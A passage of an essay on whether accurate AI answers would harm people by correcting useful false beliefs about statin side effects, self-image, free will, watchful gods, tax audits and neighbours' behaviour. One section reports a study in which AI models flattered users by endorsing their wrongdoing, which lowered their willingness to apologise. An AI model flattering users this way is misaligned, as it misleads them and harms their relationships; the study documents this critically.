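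The result applies only to people who had quit statins because of symptoms that began within two weeks. The trial also did not vary what people had heard about statins, so it cannot show how much of the nocebo effect came from true warnings. Howard and colleagues suggest that friends, the media and leaflets all contributed. In an earlier trial they mention, people on statins reported more symptoms than others only after learning that they were taking the drug. But that part of the trial was not randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

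These patients thought the statin was hurting them, but on average it hardly was. A leaflet can create this false belief with a true statement, because it usually lists the symptoms people had on the drug but not how many people had them on a placebo. The Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration made that comparison in *Effect of Statin Therapy on Muscle Symptoms* (2022), using trials with more than 120,000 people. Muscle pain or weakness affected 27.1% of people on statins and 26.6% of people on placebo.

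An AI system asked to list the side effects of a statin could therefore say that about 271 in 1,000 people in trials had muscle pain or weakness on the drug, compared with about 266 in 1,000 on a dummy pill. This is more accurate than "muscle pain is common" and less frightening. The system could add that expecting side effects can cause them, and that these symptoms are still real.

Wording also affects what patients expect. Kube, Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, found that how researchers described the likelihood of side effects changed how strongly 244 people expected them. "Ten in a hundred people get a headache" and "ninety in a hundred do not" are equally true, so an AI system can give both. It should be more careful with reassuring stories. *Positive social modeling attenuates nocebo side effects*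 found that people have fewer nocebo symptoms after seeing someone else do well, but a system that described only the happiest patients would mislead people even if every story were true.

Gentle wording would be a mistake for rare but dangerous side effects. Statins occasionally cause severe muscle breakdown, and a patient needs to know which symptoms mean she should see a doctor immediately.

AI systems should also be wary of some advice that sounds scientific, such as telling a patient with aches to stop her statin for a week and see what happens. In the SAMSON trial, symptom scores fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when people stopped statins, and on 60% of the occasions when they stopped dummy pills. Most patients who felt better after stopping would blame the statin, but the improvement is almost no evidence that the statin caused their symptoms.

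Accurate correction may have helped the SAMSON participants. After a doctor and nurse went through each person's results with them, 30 of the 60 were back on statins six months after the trial. There was no comparison group, so some might have restarted anyway, though all had intended never to take a statin again. Of those who did not restart, 18 still blamed side effects.

Fuller information cannot remove every nocebo effect. If a drug causes a sexual side effect in some men, an honest warning may produce the same complaint in others, however carefully it is worded. Some patients may prefer to hear only about the dangerous effects, and an AI system can ask patients whether they do before listing any side effects.

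### Optimism about oneself

The best-known case for unrealistic optimism is Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown's *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988). It argues that most mentally healthy people think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and expect an unrealistically bright future. Taylor and Brown thought these illusions help people to be happy, care about others and work productively.

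Randall Colvin and Jack Block replied in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental Health?* (1994) that much of the evidence did not show illusions. If most students in a study call themselves kinder than average, some are right, and researchers cannot tell which without measuring their kindness. In later work with David Funder, they compared people's self-descriptions with the opinions of friends and trained observers. People who rated themselves too favourably tended to have poor social skills.

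*Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (2019), a meta-analysis by Michael Dufner and colleagues, covered 299 samples with nearly 127,000 people. People with inflated views of themselves were on average more satisfied with life and less depressed, and in studies that followed people over time, inflated views predicted later well-being. People with inflated self-views also made a good impression on strangers, but that advantage was gone once others knew them well. Those who exaggerated their talents came across as capable but rather cold.

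This is decent evidence that a flattering self-image benefits the person who has it. It is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because most of the studies asked people to rate their own happiness. Someone who overrates her intelligence may also overrate her happiness.

Beliefs about money are easier to check. *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be* (2021), by David de Meza and Chris Dawson, used 18 years of survey data on about 1,600 British people to compare what they expected to happen to their finances with what then happened. People with realistic expectations had higher long-run well-being than both optimists and pessimists. The study cannot prove that mistaken expectations lowered well-being, but they could have, for example if an optimist borrowed against a pay rise that never came and still had to repay the loan.

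The two findings are compatible. Someone can overestimate his own wit for decades without financial harm, but a false belief about next year's income affects which loans and contracts he signs. An accurate AI system is therefore more useful to someone asking whether he can afford a mortgage than to someone asking whether his jokes are funny.

Overconfidence may also benefit people when they compete. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011), Dominic Johnson and James Fowler modelled two rivals who want the same prize. Neither is sure who is stronger, and each claims the prize only if he thinks he is the stronger one. If both claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one wins the prize. If only one claims it, he gets it without a fight.

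Suppose a prize is worth 10, each rival loses 2 by fighting, and the two are equally likely to be the stronger. A fight is then worth 3 to each of them on average (half of 10, minus 2), while backing down is worth nothing. A rival whose overconfidence makes him claim the prize whenever he is unsure will do better than one who backs down. If each loses 8 by fighting, a fight is worth −3 on average, and the overconfident rival does worse. Johnson and Fowler similarly found that overconfidence spreads when the prize is large compared with what rivals lose by fighting.

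But a man who knew his true chances and did this calculation would also claim the prize when fighting cost 2. In the model, overconfidence makes up for the poor rule of competing only when you think you are stronger. An AI system that corrected his opinion of himself and explained the calculation would leave him no worse off.

His overconfidence also harms his rival. If one man claims the prize and the other backs down, they end up with 10 between them. If both are overconfident and fight, they end up with 6, so the overconfidence that benefits each man leaves the pair worse off.

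Sometimes a false belief harms the person who holds it but benefits others. Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch argued in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (2001) that people who trust their own judgement too much try things that imitators would not, and everyone else learns from the results. Zollman's stubborn doctors help their colleagues in a similar way. If a woman puts her savings into a restaurant that will probably fail, its failure may show others what kind of food local people don't want. Honest advice about her chances would be good for her and slightly bad for her neighbours, but few people would think it right to let her lose her savings for their sake.

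### Flattering AI and the willingness to apologise

Many AI systems already supply comforting beliefs. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had agreed that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

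In two experiments with 1,605 people, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these quarrels. Some read a reply that endorsed their behaviour, while others read one that agreed with the forum's verdict. Those who read the flattering reply were less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, trying to put things right or changing their own behaviour. Their willingness was 28% lower in one experiment and 21% lower in the other.

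In a third experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI system that was either flattering or critical. Those who talked to the flattering one were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 50% of the letters written after flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% after criticism.

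The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may be part of the explanation. Warmth of tone made no clear difference to people's willingness to repair the quarrel. Whether participants thought the reply came from a person or a machine did not matter either.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from flattery making people worse and how much from criticism making them better. In the third experiment, nobody checked who had been at fault, so the critical system must sometimes have blamed the wrong person. The researchers measured intentions and letters, but not whether anyone made up with a friend. Still, the imagined quarrels come close to a test of a comforting falsehood, since the forum had judged the behaviour wrong. The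 falsehood made people less inclined to cooperate.

People still rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the system more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "honest". A company that trained its system to please users would probably get more flattery. Even if some false beliefs help society, customers' preferences are a poor guide to which ones to protect.

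All of this flattery was about the user, and a false but generous belief about the other person could have the opposite effect, just as couples did better when they thought their partners were honest, whether or not they were right. A woman who wrongly thinks her brother missed her birthday because he was ill will probably ring him sooner than if she knew he had gone to the races.

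## Beliefs said to keep people honest: free will, watchful gods and tax audits

Some beliefs may restrain people who could do wrong without getting caught. A student may resist cheating because he believes he has free will, a villager may leave a stranger's money alone because she thinks a god is watching, and a shopkeeper may declare all his sales because he expects the tax office to check. An AI system that weakened one of these beliefs would make people behave worse only if the belief had been restraining them.

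### Free will and cheating

In *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, Vohs and Schooler (2008) reported the first experimental support for Smilansky's fears about free will. They gave 30 students a passage from a book by Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. Some read that rational people, including most scientists, now recognise free will as an illusion. Others read a passage about consciousness that did not mention free will.

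The students then did 20 sums in their heads. The experimenter told them that a fault would make the computer show each answer unless they pressed the space bar, and that nobody would know whether they had. Students who had read the attack on free will let an average of 14 answers appear, compared with just under 10 for the others.

Failing to press a key could be laziness rather than dishonesty, so Vohs and Schooler ran a second experiment with 122 students in which cheating took some effort. Some students spent a minute thinking about each of 15 statements against free will, such as "Ultimately, we are biological computers". Others thought about statements in favour of free will, or about dull facts such as how many countries grow sugar. All three groups then answered 15 hard test questions, marked their own work, shredded it and took a dollar for each answer they said was right. The students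 who had read the statements against free will took more money than the other two groups, and more than students whose answers the experimenter had marked.

Neither result is very strong. Judging by the averages and spreads that Vohs and Schooler report, a gap as large as the first experiment's would turn up by chance about 2% of the time if the passage had no effect on cheating, though they put the figure below 1%. In the second experiment, they knew only how much money each group of two to five students took, so one greedy student could have raised a whole group's average. In a corrected version of the paper, the overall difference between the five conditions narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.068), but the difference between students who read material against free will and everyone else is still significant.

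*Many Labs 5*, a project that repeated earlier psychology experiments, ran the first experiment again with 621 people. Cheating rose by only 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. But belief in free will hardly changed either, even among people who read an easier version of the argument. So the replication shows that the passage has little effect, but not what would happen if people really stopped believing in free will. One hint is that participants who believed less in free will were no more likely to cheat.

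*Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020), by Nadelhoffer and colleagues, reports five more studies with almost 2,500 people in total. These studies also did not reliably shift the belief, and they found little sign of a link with cheating. FORRT's *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 2008 work and records them all as failures, though two come from the same project, Many Labs 5.

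The most complete evidence is *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, including Schooler, 2022), a meta-analysis of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much arguments against free will changed people's beliefs and behaviour.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect | Effect after correcting for bias |
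|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.31 to −0.33 |
| Antisocial behaviour of all kinds | 23 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 (could be chance) | 0.00 |
| Willingness to punish | 9 | −0.15 (could be chance) | 0.00 |

The corrections make such a difference because small experiments tended to find large effects on behaviour, while large experiments found almost none. This pattern appears when researchers publish the small studies that worked but not the others. The correction estimates what a very large study would find. It is unreliable with only eight or nine experiments, so the estimates of zero for cheating and punishment are rough. The uncorrected figure for cheating is also unreliable. The effect was 0.94 in experiments that had clearly changed people's beliefs and 0.02 in the rest, and three of the four results behind the larger figure came from Vohs and Schooler's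 paper.

None of this proves that belief in free will has no effect on honesty, because the experiments barely changed the belief. Suppose that weakening the belief by one standard deviation would increase cheating by 0.2 standard deviations. A text that weakens belief by 0.29 would then increase cheating by about 0.06, and researchers would need more than 4,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that. The change in belief also seems to fade within an hour or so. It averaged 0.38 in experiments that measured it straight after the text and 0.21 in those that measured it after another task. Smilansky is worried about a society that has given up on free will, which a short laboratory experiment can't reproduce.

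People who believe more strongly in free will say they are more willing to help others. But FORRT's *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free* lists a 2023 replication in which dualism, the belief that the mind is separate from the body, was the better predictor. The link with free will may therefore be due to another belief that goes along with it. Unlike Smilansky, some philosophers have hoped that giving up belief in free will would make people less vengeful, but the punishment figures support them no more than the cheating figures support him.

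### Gods who watch and punish

*Cross-cultural dataset for the evolution of religion and morality project* describes a game that researchers have used to study belief in watchful gods, and that makes cheating easy. The player has 30 coins, two cups and a die with two colours. One cup might belong to the player and the other to a stranger of the same religion who lives far away. Before each roll, the player silently chooses a cup. If the die shows one colour, the coin goes into the chosen cup, and if it shows the other, into the other cup.

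Nobody else knows which cup the player had in mind, so a player who dislikes the result can pretend to have chosen the other one. An honest player will put about 15 coins in the stranger's cup, and will put in 10 or fewer only about one time in twenty. A single low score doesn't prove that someone cheated, but if a whole village averages 12, some of its people almost certainly did.

In *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality* (2016), Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues found that people gave more coins to distant strangers of their own religion if they thought their god knew more about human behaviour and punished more of it. *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (2019), by Martin Lang and colleagues, extended the work to 2,228 people and added a second game in which players could divide ten coins however they liked.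 Belief in a watching, punishing god again went with more generosity to fellow believers. Results for people of other religions varied from place to place, according to LEVYNA, a Czech religion research laboratory that took part in the study. Where groups were not hostile to each other, such gods may have encouraged sharing with outsiders too.

Although the stakes were substantial, at about a day's local wage across all the games, Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues (2023) describe the association as "small but robust" in *Gods are watching and so what?* They used the same data to test whether it matters what a god cares about. Participants had listed the things that anger their god, and the researchers calculated how many of these were moral offences, such as hurting other people. Players whose gods cared more about morality were not reliably fairer with the coins. If belief in gods does make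 people more honest, fear of being watched may matter more than the god's moral teaching.

But these games compare people who already hold different beliefs, and people who fear a punishing god may differ in other ways. They may have stricter parents, or neighbours who would shun a cheat. People who are already generous may also find it natural to imagine a god who dislikes selfishness. In any of these cases, a player could lose his faith and still put as much in the stranger's cup as before.

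Experiments that remind people of their beliefs get closer to a causal test. Bendixen and colleagues cite one in which Ik people in Uganda gave more money to a needy, anonymous member of their community after a reminder that supernatural punishment was possible. This is evidence that the belief can affect behaviour while people have it in mind, but it doesn't show how the same people would behave ten years after they stopped believing, when they would have had time to find other reasons to be honest. Bendixen and colleagues also cite a set of games that found no clear link between fear of supernatural punishment and gifts to charity.

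Denmark and Sweden are among the world's least religious and least corrupt countries, so a society can evidently stay honest even if few people fear a god. Their courts and tax offices work well, which gives even cynics a reason to behave honestly. Belief in a watchful god might be harder to replace in a village with no police within a day's walk.

Coin games cannot test whether a belief in watchful gods is false. Some of the beliefs in these studies probably are, because the players included Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, Hindus in Mauritius and Christians in Brazil, whose beliefs about the gods cannot all be true. Yet the association with generosity appeared across societies with different gods, which is mild evidence that a religion need not be true to make people good.

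### Telling firms the truth about tax audits

Beliefs about audit risk are much easier to correct, because the risk is a number. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2021) worked with Uruguay's tax authority on letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Some firms received a general letter about the authority's work. Others received the same letter with the chance of an audit at least once in the next three years and the usual penalty for evasion, both taken from the records of similar firms. The true chance averaged 11.7%, and the penalty averaged 30.6% of the unpaid tax, on top of the tax itself.

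Nine months later, the researchers surveyed some of the owners anonymously. Those who had received no information about audits put their chance of being audited at 40.7% on average, about three and a half times the true rate. Their average guess about the penalty was 30.5%, almost exactly right. Owners who had received the figures gave lower estimates of the audit risk, so the letters partly corrected the overestimate. Only about a quarter of the invited owners started the survey, and the rest may have held different beliefs.

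If owners cared only about money, the correction should have made them evade more. Suppose a shopkeeper could hide sales on which he owes $1,000 in tax, and an audit would certainly find them. If audited, he would have to pay about $1,306. Hiding the sales would cost him about $530 on average at a 40.7% risk of audit, but only about $150 at the true risk, so learning the truth makes evasion much more tempting. Both amounts are less than the $1,000 he owes, however, so the exaggerated belief cannot be the whole reason he pays.

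The opposite happened. Firms that received the audit figures paid 7.0% more value added tax, a tax on sales, over the next year than firms that received the general letter. In the second year the difference was half as large and could have been due to chance. A letter that truthfully said evasion doubles a firm's chance of an audit worked equally well. A gentler message described the schools, police cars and hospital hours the government could pay for if people evaded less. It raised payments by 5.1% in the first year, but the effect had vanished by the second.

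Bergolo and colleagues think that the mention of audits frightened owners, who then gave little thought to the odds. They could test this because each letter took its figures from a random sample of 50 similar firms, so one firm might be told that its chance of an audit was 8% and a similar firm that its chance was 15%, without deceiving either. The firms given the higher figure did not pay more. In a separate group of high-risk firms, the tax authority told some that they had a 25% chance of an audit the following year and others that they had a 50% chance, and then audited them at those rates. The higher chance made no detectable difference to payments either.

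This is the closest thing to a direct test of what happens when people learn that a useful belief is exaggerated, and the correction did no harm. But the letter reminded owners of the threat while telling them it was smaller than they thought, and it came by certified mail from the agency that audits them. A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot about his chances of an audit gets the 12% figure without an official letter. The comparison between letters with different figures is more relevant to him, because every owner in it had the same reason to be frightened. It suggests that the figure itself would not change his behavior much. A better test would have a chatbot give some owners the true rate and merely mention audits to others.

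Firms elsewhere may pay more attention to the odds. In a field experiment on payroll tax in Bulgaria, Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz (2024) found that both audit threats and moral appeals improved compliance. The revenue gain from a high audit probability was 50% larger than the gain from moral appeals, and neglect of probabilities played only a minor role. If Bulgarian owners also overestimate their risk of an audit, a chatbot that told them the true odds could reduce tax revenue somewhat.

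A government in that position could make the exaggerated belief true. If AI allowed tax inspectors to check 40% of firms instead of 12%, owners who expected a 40% risk of an audit would be right, and an honest chatbot would confirm it.

### Correcting a number and reporting a dispute

An AI system can state a published audit rate, though most tax authorities don't publish theirs. Well-informed people disagree about whether people have free will and whether a god exists, so an AI system can't settle those questions in the same way. An accurate answer explains the disagreement and the main reasons on each side.

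By that standard, the passage Vohs and Schooler used was not an accurate correction. Students read that rational people had already rejected free will, with no mention of the many philosophers who are compatibilists. Since even one-sided passages like this changed beliefs only slightly, a fair account of the debate would probably change them less.

Reporting a dispute can still weaken a belief. A woman who is certain that a god punishes thieves may become less certain when she learns that thoughtful people doubt it. The effect should depend on what she already knew. If she lives in Chicago, she has already met atheists, but if everyone in her village worships the same god, a chatbot may be the first to tell her that many people do not.

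Evidence may also be able to correct parts of a disputed belief. If the woman thinks that thieves always fall ill within a year, records from the local court and clinic could show that they don't. An AI system can tell her so without taking a position on whether her god exists. She could answer that the punishment comes after death, which no records could contradict. Accurate AI may therefore weaken belief in divine punishment during this life more than belief in punishment after death, even though the threat of quick, visible punishment might be the better deterrent.

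The distinction is easy to abuse in both directions. A company that wanted to protect tax revenue could have its AI say that experts disagree about audit rates, even though the tax authority has counted the audits. A company with strong views about religion could have its AI present the company's side of an open question as settled. Either AI would mislead people about how much is known, which is a factual matter even when the underlying question is not.

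### Religious people and AI

In two surveys of 695 Americans in 2025, Zheng, Law and colleagues found that people who were more religious, or who prayed and attended services more often, asked chatbots for moral advice more often (*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*). This seems to be mainly because they seek moral advice more often from everyone, including friends and family. They were also somewhat more inclined to see AI as a moral authority. These correlations don't show that religion makes people turn to AI, and the surveys did not examine what the chatbots said or whether anyone's faith changed.

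They do suggest that reluctance to use AI will not protect believers from it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to forgive her sister may then ask whether God will punish her if she doesn't. The answer could strengthen her belief as easily as weaken it, because some chatbots act as spiritual guides or even gods. Zheng and colleagues mention an AI "priest" on the website Catholic.com that lost its clerical title within two days of launching, after a public backlash. A chatbot that claimed to speak for God would give people a new false belief, whether or not their existing beliefs were true.

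Some evidence suggests that machines can weaken religion without arguing against it. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which robot preachers reduced people's religious commitment. Religion has also tended to decline faster in countries whose industries use more robots, even after allowing for differences in national income. One possible reason is that people pray less when they have other ways to solve their problems, and children who see less prayer grow up less devout. But many other things change in a country that is automating its factories, so robots may not be the cause of the decline.

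## Beliefs about how other people behave

A shopkeeper who isn't afraid of God or the tax office may still declare all his sales because he thinks other shopkeepers declare theirs. If he asks an AI system how many of them do, the answer could make him more or less honest, depending on whether the true figure is higher or lower than he thought.

### Why cooperation runs down

*Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) studied this kind of behaviour with 140 students in Zurich. The students played in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens, worth real money, and could keep them or put them into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor got back only 0.4.

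If all four contributed everything, each ended with 32 tokens instead of 20. But if one student kept her 20 tokens while the other three contributed everything, she ended with 44 and they each ended with 24. A student always earned more by keeping her tokens, whatever the others did.

The researchers asked each student how much they would contribute for each average contribution the others might make, from 0 to 20 tokens. About 55% were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another 23% gave nothing no matter what the others gave. Another 12% gave more as others did, but only up to a point, and the remaining 10% followed no clear pattern.

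The same students also played ten ordinary rounds, in new groups each time, and guessed beforehand what the others would contribute. Contributions averaged 8 tokens at the start and then fell, even though the students overestimated one another's contributions in almost every round.

The reason is that most conditional cooperators don't quite match what they expect from others. On average, the students said they would contribute about 1 token plus 0.425 for every token the others gave. If everyone follows this rule and expects the others to do what they did last time, people who start out expecting 8 tokens give 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1. If somebody first convinces them that the others will give 16, they give 7.8, then 4.3, then 2.8, so the false belief delays the decline by about one round.

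The real decline was slower, because the students gave more than their stated rules implied and were slow to revise their expectations. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players who fully matched what they expected from others, contributions hardly fell. They concluded that growing pessimism did not cause the decline and that selfish players only sped it up. To keep people contributing, they think a group needs something more, such as communication, punishment for free riders or well-designed institutions.

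A flattering belief about other people soon stops doing much good if everyone can see what the others contributed, but it could last much longer where contributions are hidden. People don't see their neighbours' tax returns, for example, so an AI system with the national figures could be the first to tell a taxpayer how honest other taxpayers are.

### One true report, two outcomes

Suppose 100 people can each contribute to a common good, such as a flood defence. Thirty always contribute, 20 never do, and the other 50 contribute only if they expect at least half of all 100 to.

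Suppose 15 of these 50 now contribute because they wrongly think at least half of everyone does, which brings the total to 45. If they learn from a truthful report that 45% contribute, those 15 stop, and the total falls to 30.

Now suppose that 25 of the 50 contribute, for a total of 55. The other 25 hold back because they wrongly think that fewer than half contribute. After a truthful report of 55%, they contribute too, and the total rises to 80. The two towns differed by ten contributors before the reports and by 50 after them, although both reports were accurate.

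A lie could increase contributions in the first town. If someone announced that 55% contribute, all 50 conditional cooperators would join in, and it would then be true that at least half do. This lie is easier to excuse than most noble lies because people would need to believe it only until the next count.

But a true statement could also work: "80 of you would contribute if you expected half to." Or the town could ask people to sign a pledge that takes effect only if 50 people sign. All 80 could then sign without risking paying while most of the town does not. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use this method, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. An AI system that reported only the 45% would be accurate, but it would leave out what matters most to the town, which is that 80 people would contribute if they expected half to.

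Real people change their behavior more gradually than the 50 in the example. The students in Zurich adjusted their contributions by degrees, so a report that moved their expectations by 10 points would have moved their contributions by less. Still, whether accurate information raises or lowers contributions depends on whether people think too badly or too well of one another.

### Too gloomy or too trusting?

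People are often wrong about each other. In *Misperceptions About Others*, Bursztyn and Yang (2022) reviewed 81 papers that measured 434 beliefs about other people, including their incomes, politics and donations to charity. More than half of people came reasonably close to the truth on only a fifth of the beliefs. On about 80% of the beliefs, at least one and a half times as many people erred in one direction as in the other.

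Bursztyn and Yang measured how lopsided the errors were, but not whether they made other people look better or worse. Underestimating how many people vote and overestimating how many cheat would both count as lopsided. Their review therefore doesn't show whether people are too gloomy about others overall. It does suggest that people judge their own group more accurately than the other side, though the studies that compared the two were mostly about American politics.

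The best evidence that people are too pessimistic about others comes from a study of lost wallets. Alain Cohn and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 wallets at banks, hotels and other institutions in 40 countries, and waited to see whether staff would contact the owner. In virtually all the countries, staff were more likely to do so if the wallet contained more money, according to Marginal Revolution's *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019). Overall, they contacted the owners of about 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with some. In three countries the researchers also tried wallets containing $94.14, and staff contacted the owners of 72% of them, Scientific American reported.

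Hardly anyone expected this. Nearly 300 Americans surveyed thought people would be less honest when the wallet held more money, and 279 economists and other experts also expected people to keep it, according to the University of Michigan. Cohn thinks we wrongly assume other people are selfish, when most care more about seeing themselves as honest than about a small windfall, the University of Zurich reported.

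People are partly right about strangers, though. Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues, in *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?*, found that people return more lost wallets in countries where more people say that others can be trusted. People seem to know roughly whether they live in an honest country, even if they misjudge how the money in a wallet affects a stranger's honesty.

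Rui Pei and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap among more than 5,000 American students, who thought their fellow students were less empathetic than those students said they were. Students who thought poorly of their peers were less willing to approach them and became more isolated over time. The researchers then showed some students the survey figures and encouraged them to take small social risks, such as starting a conversation. Those students had larger social networks months later. Part of the benefit may have come from the encouragement. The survey figures may also overstate how empathetic students are, since few people describe themselves as cold.

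The largest set of figures is about climate change. In 2021 and 2022, the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. While 69% said yes, respondents guessed on average that only 43% of their compatriots would. *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute* (Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti, 2025) reports the same mistake among people who attend international negotiations, based on a survey of 191 people at the 2024 assembly.

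But people don't always do what they tell pollsters they would do. Kevin Tiede and colleagues asked people in a survey whether they would donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, then gave them the chance to do it. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) reports that 37% said they would donate and 4% did. Participants slightly underestimated how many others would say they would donate, but they guessed that 23% had donated, far more than the actual 4%.

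The table sets these figures beside those from an American experiment on carbon taxes, Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite, in *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies*.

| What people were guessing | True share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Would give 1% of income to fight warming (125 countries) | 69% | 43% |
| Support a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies (US voters) | 66% | about 61% |
| Said they would donate 1% of income to WWF | 37% | about 34% |
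| Donated to WWF | 4% | 23% |

Tiede and colleagues think much of the error comes from how people guess when they are unsure, rather than from pessimism or trust. People who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess nearer the middle, so they underestimate large majorities and overestimate small minorities, according to the University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published*. This fits the carbon tax and the donations well. It fits the 125-country survey less well, because a pull towards the middle might turn 69% into 60% but should not turn it into 43%. It should also have pushed guesses about the 37% up, not down. Some of the error therefore seems to come from real pessimism about other people's intentions.

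Or perhaps people are discounting what others say. Bursztyn and Yang point out that when people want to look good, their answers about others may be closer to the truth than their answers about themselves. If only a small share of the 69% would actually pay each month, then 43% is too high a forecast of what people will do. An AI system that told someone "69% of people would contribute" would have to add that this is what people told a pollster, because otherwise it would be using a true figure to mislead, even if for a good cause.

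On this evidence, people underestimate how likely a stranger is to return a wallet, and probably how much their neighbours care. They overestimate how many others will give up their own money for a common cause, both in the Zurich game and in the WWF survey. Accurate answers should therefore make people more willing to ask a stranger for help, but could make them less willing to donate.

Because guesses are pulled towards the middle, residents of a town where 90% of people pay for their bus tickets will tend to guess too low, and learning the truth will reassure them. If only 10% pay, residents will tend to guess too high, and the truth will discourage the few who do. Accurate AI would then widen the gap between towns by strengthening good behaviour where it is already common and weakening it where it is rare.

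### What people do with the true figure

People generally accept corrections to their beliefs about others. True information moved people at least halfway to the truth in about 40% of the studies where Bursztyn and Yang could measure the shift, and it did not push them past the truth in any of them. Behaviour changed less. Most of the large effects appeared in studies that measured behaviour straight after the correction, while many studies that measured it later found little or no effect. These studies also differed in other ways, so the delay may not explain the smaller effects.

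In one of the successes, in Saudi Arabia, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most young married men in Riyadh privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, where most people hold a view but wrongly think most others reject it. After learning the true figure, 32% of the men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the men who weren't told. The correction helped because the men already wanted to do something and had misjudged what their neighbours would think of it.

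Galdikiene and colleagues tested what happens when some people underestimate public support for a climate policy and others overestimate it. They asked 1,587 American Democrats and Republicans to guess what percentage of voters supported a carbon tax, then told about half of them the true figure, 66%. Afterward, everyone divided $10 between themselves and a group that lobbies for climate policies.

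People who had guessed too low learned that the tax was more popular than they thought, but they gave no more than similar people who had not seen the figure. Those who had guessed 66% or higher learned that it was less popular than they thought, and they gave about 60 cents less, from a starting point of about $2.70. If this pattern is common, correcting everybody could reduce contributions even in a society whose errors cancel out on average.

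Galdikiene and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might respond more to learning that others give little than to learning that others give a lot. Giving less saves people money, and people dislike paying when others don't. The researchers also cite a similar result from tax experiments in three European countries, where examples of low compliance increased evasion but examples of high compliance had no significant effect.

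However, Andre and colleagues found the reverse in another American experiment, as Galdikiene and colleagues acknowledge. Telling people how many Americans try to fight global warming raised donations, almost entirely among those who had underestimated the number, and those who had overestimated it did not give less. The results may differ because a carbon tax reminds people what climate policy will cost them, while the vaguer idea of fighting global warming does not.

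Other experiments found no effect on behaviour. Tiede and colleagues told some participants that 68% of people were willing to donate to WWF, and told other participants that only 4% had donated. Neither figure clearly changed how many participants donated. This is only weak evidence that the discouraging figure was harmless, because when about 4% of people donate, the number of donors cannot fall much. The University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little* describes a German study in which learning about public support had no meaningful effect on people's own beliefs or intentions.

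Behavior in front of others may respond differently. Galdikiene and colleagues also asked participants how much they would need to be paid to discuss climate policy by video with someone from their own party. Those who had seen the 66% figure asked for about $1.50 less, after adjusting for differences between the groups, though the evidence is fairly weak. The change came from Republicans, who may have worried less about an awkward conversation once they knew that the tax was popular.

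### When the truth about bad behaviour does harm

Wesley Schultz and colleagues (2007) ran the best-known small-scale study showing a norm hazard. They left notes on the doors of about 290 homes in San Marcos, California, listing the household's electricity use and the average for its neighbours. Households that had used more than average cut back, but those that had used less increased their use, presumably because they learned that they had been making more effort than their neighbours.

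On some of the notes, the researchers also drew a smiling face if the household used less than average, or a frowning one if it used more. Households that got the smiling face kept their use low, and the heavy users still cut back. The plain note had only told people what their neighbours did, while the face also showed that using less was good.

This remedy is easy to apply, and an AI system could use it honestly. When someone learns that she pays more into the village hall fund than her neighbours do, the system could add that they approve of people who pay, if there is evidence of this. Inventing the approval, or praising her only to keep her paying, would be less honest.

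A message can also do harm without telling people anything new. Nic Cheeseman and Caryn Peiffer tested anti-corruption messages on a representative sample of people in Lagos, Nigeria. Some people heard one of five short messages, and many then played a game in which they could pay a bribe to win more money. The messages generally failed to reduce bribery, and some increased it.

The harm was concentrated among people who already thought corruption was very common, so they can hardly have learned this from the messages. More likely, the messages reminded them of it just before they had to decide whether to pay a bribe. Not all the messages emphasized how common corruption was, and one described the government's successes against it.

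If reminders of corruption cause the harm, a poster campaign is more dangerous than a chatbot. A poster reminds thousands of people who were not thinking about corruption, whereas someone who asks an AI system how common bribery is in Lagos is already thinking about it. The risk is greater when the system raises the subject itself, for example by warning a man who asked how to renew his driving licence that most applicants pay a bribe.

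Withholding the warning could hurt him, however. If officials routinely demand bribes, he needs to know so he can bring a witness or apply online. A system could tell him both that bribes are common and how to get the licence without paying one. None of the messages in Lagos gave people a way to avoid paying in the game.

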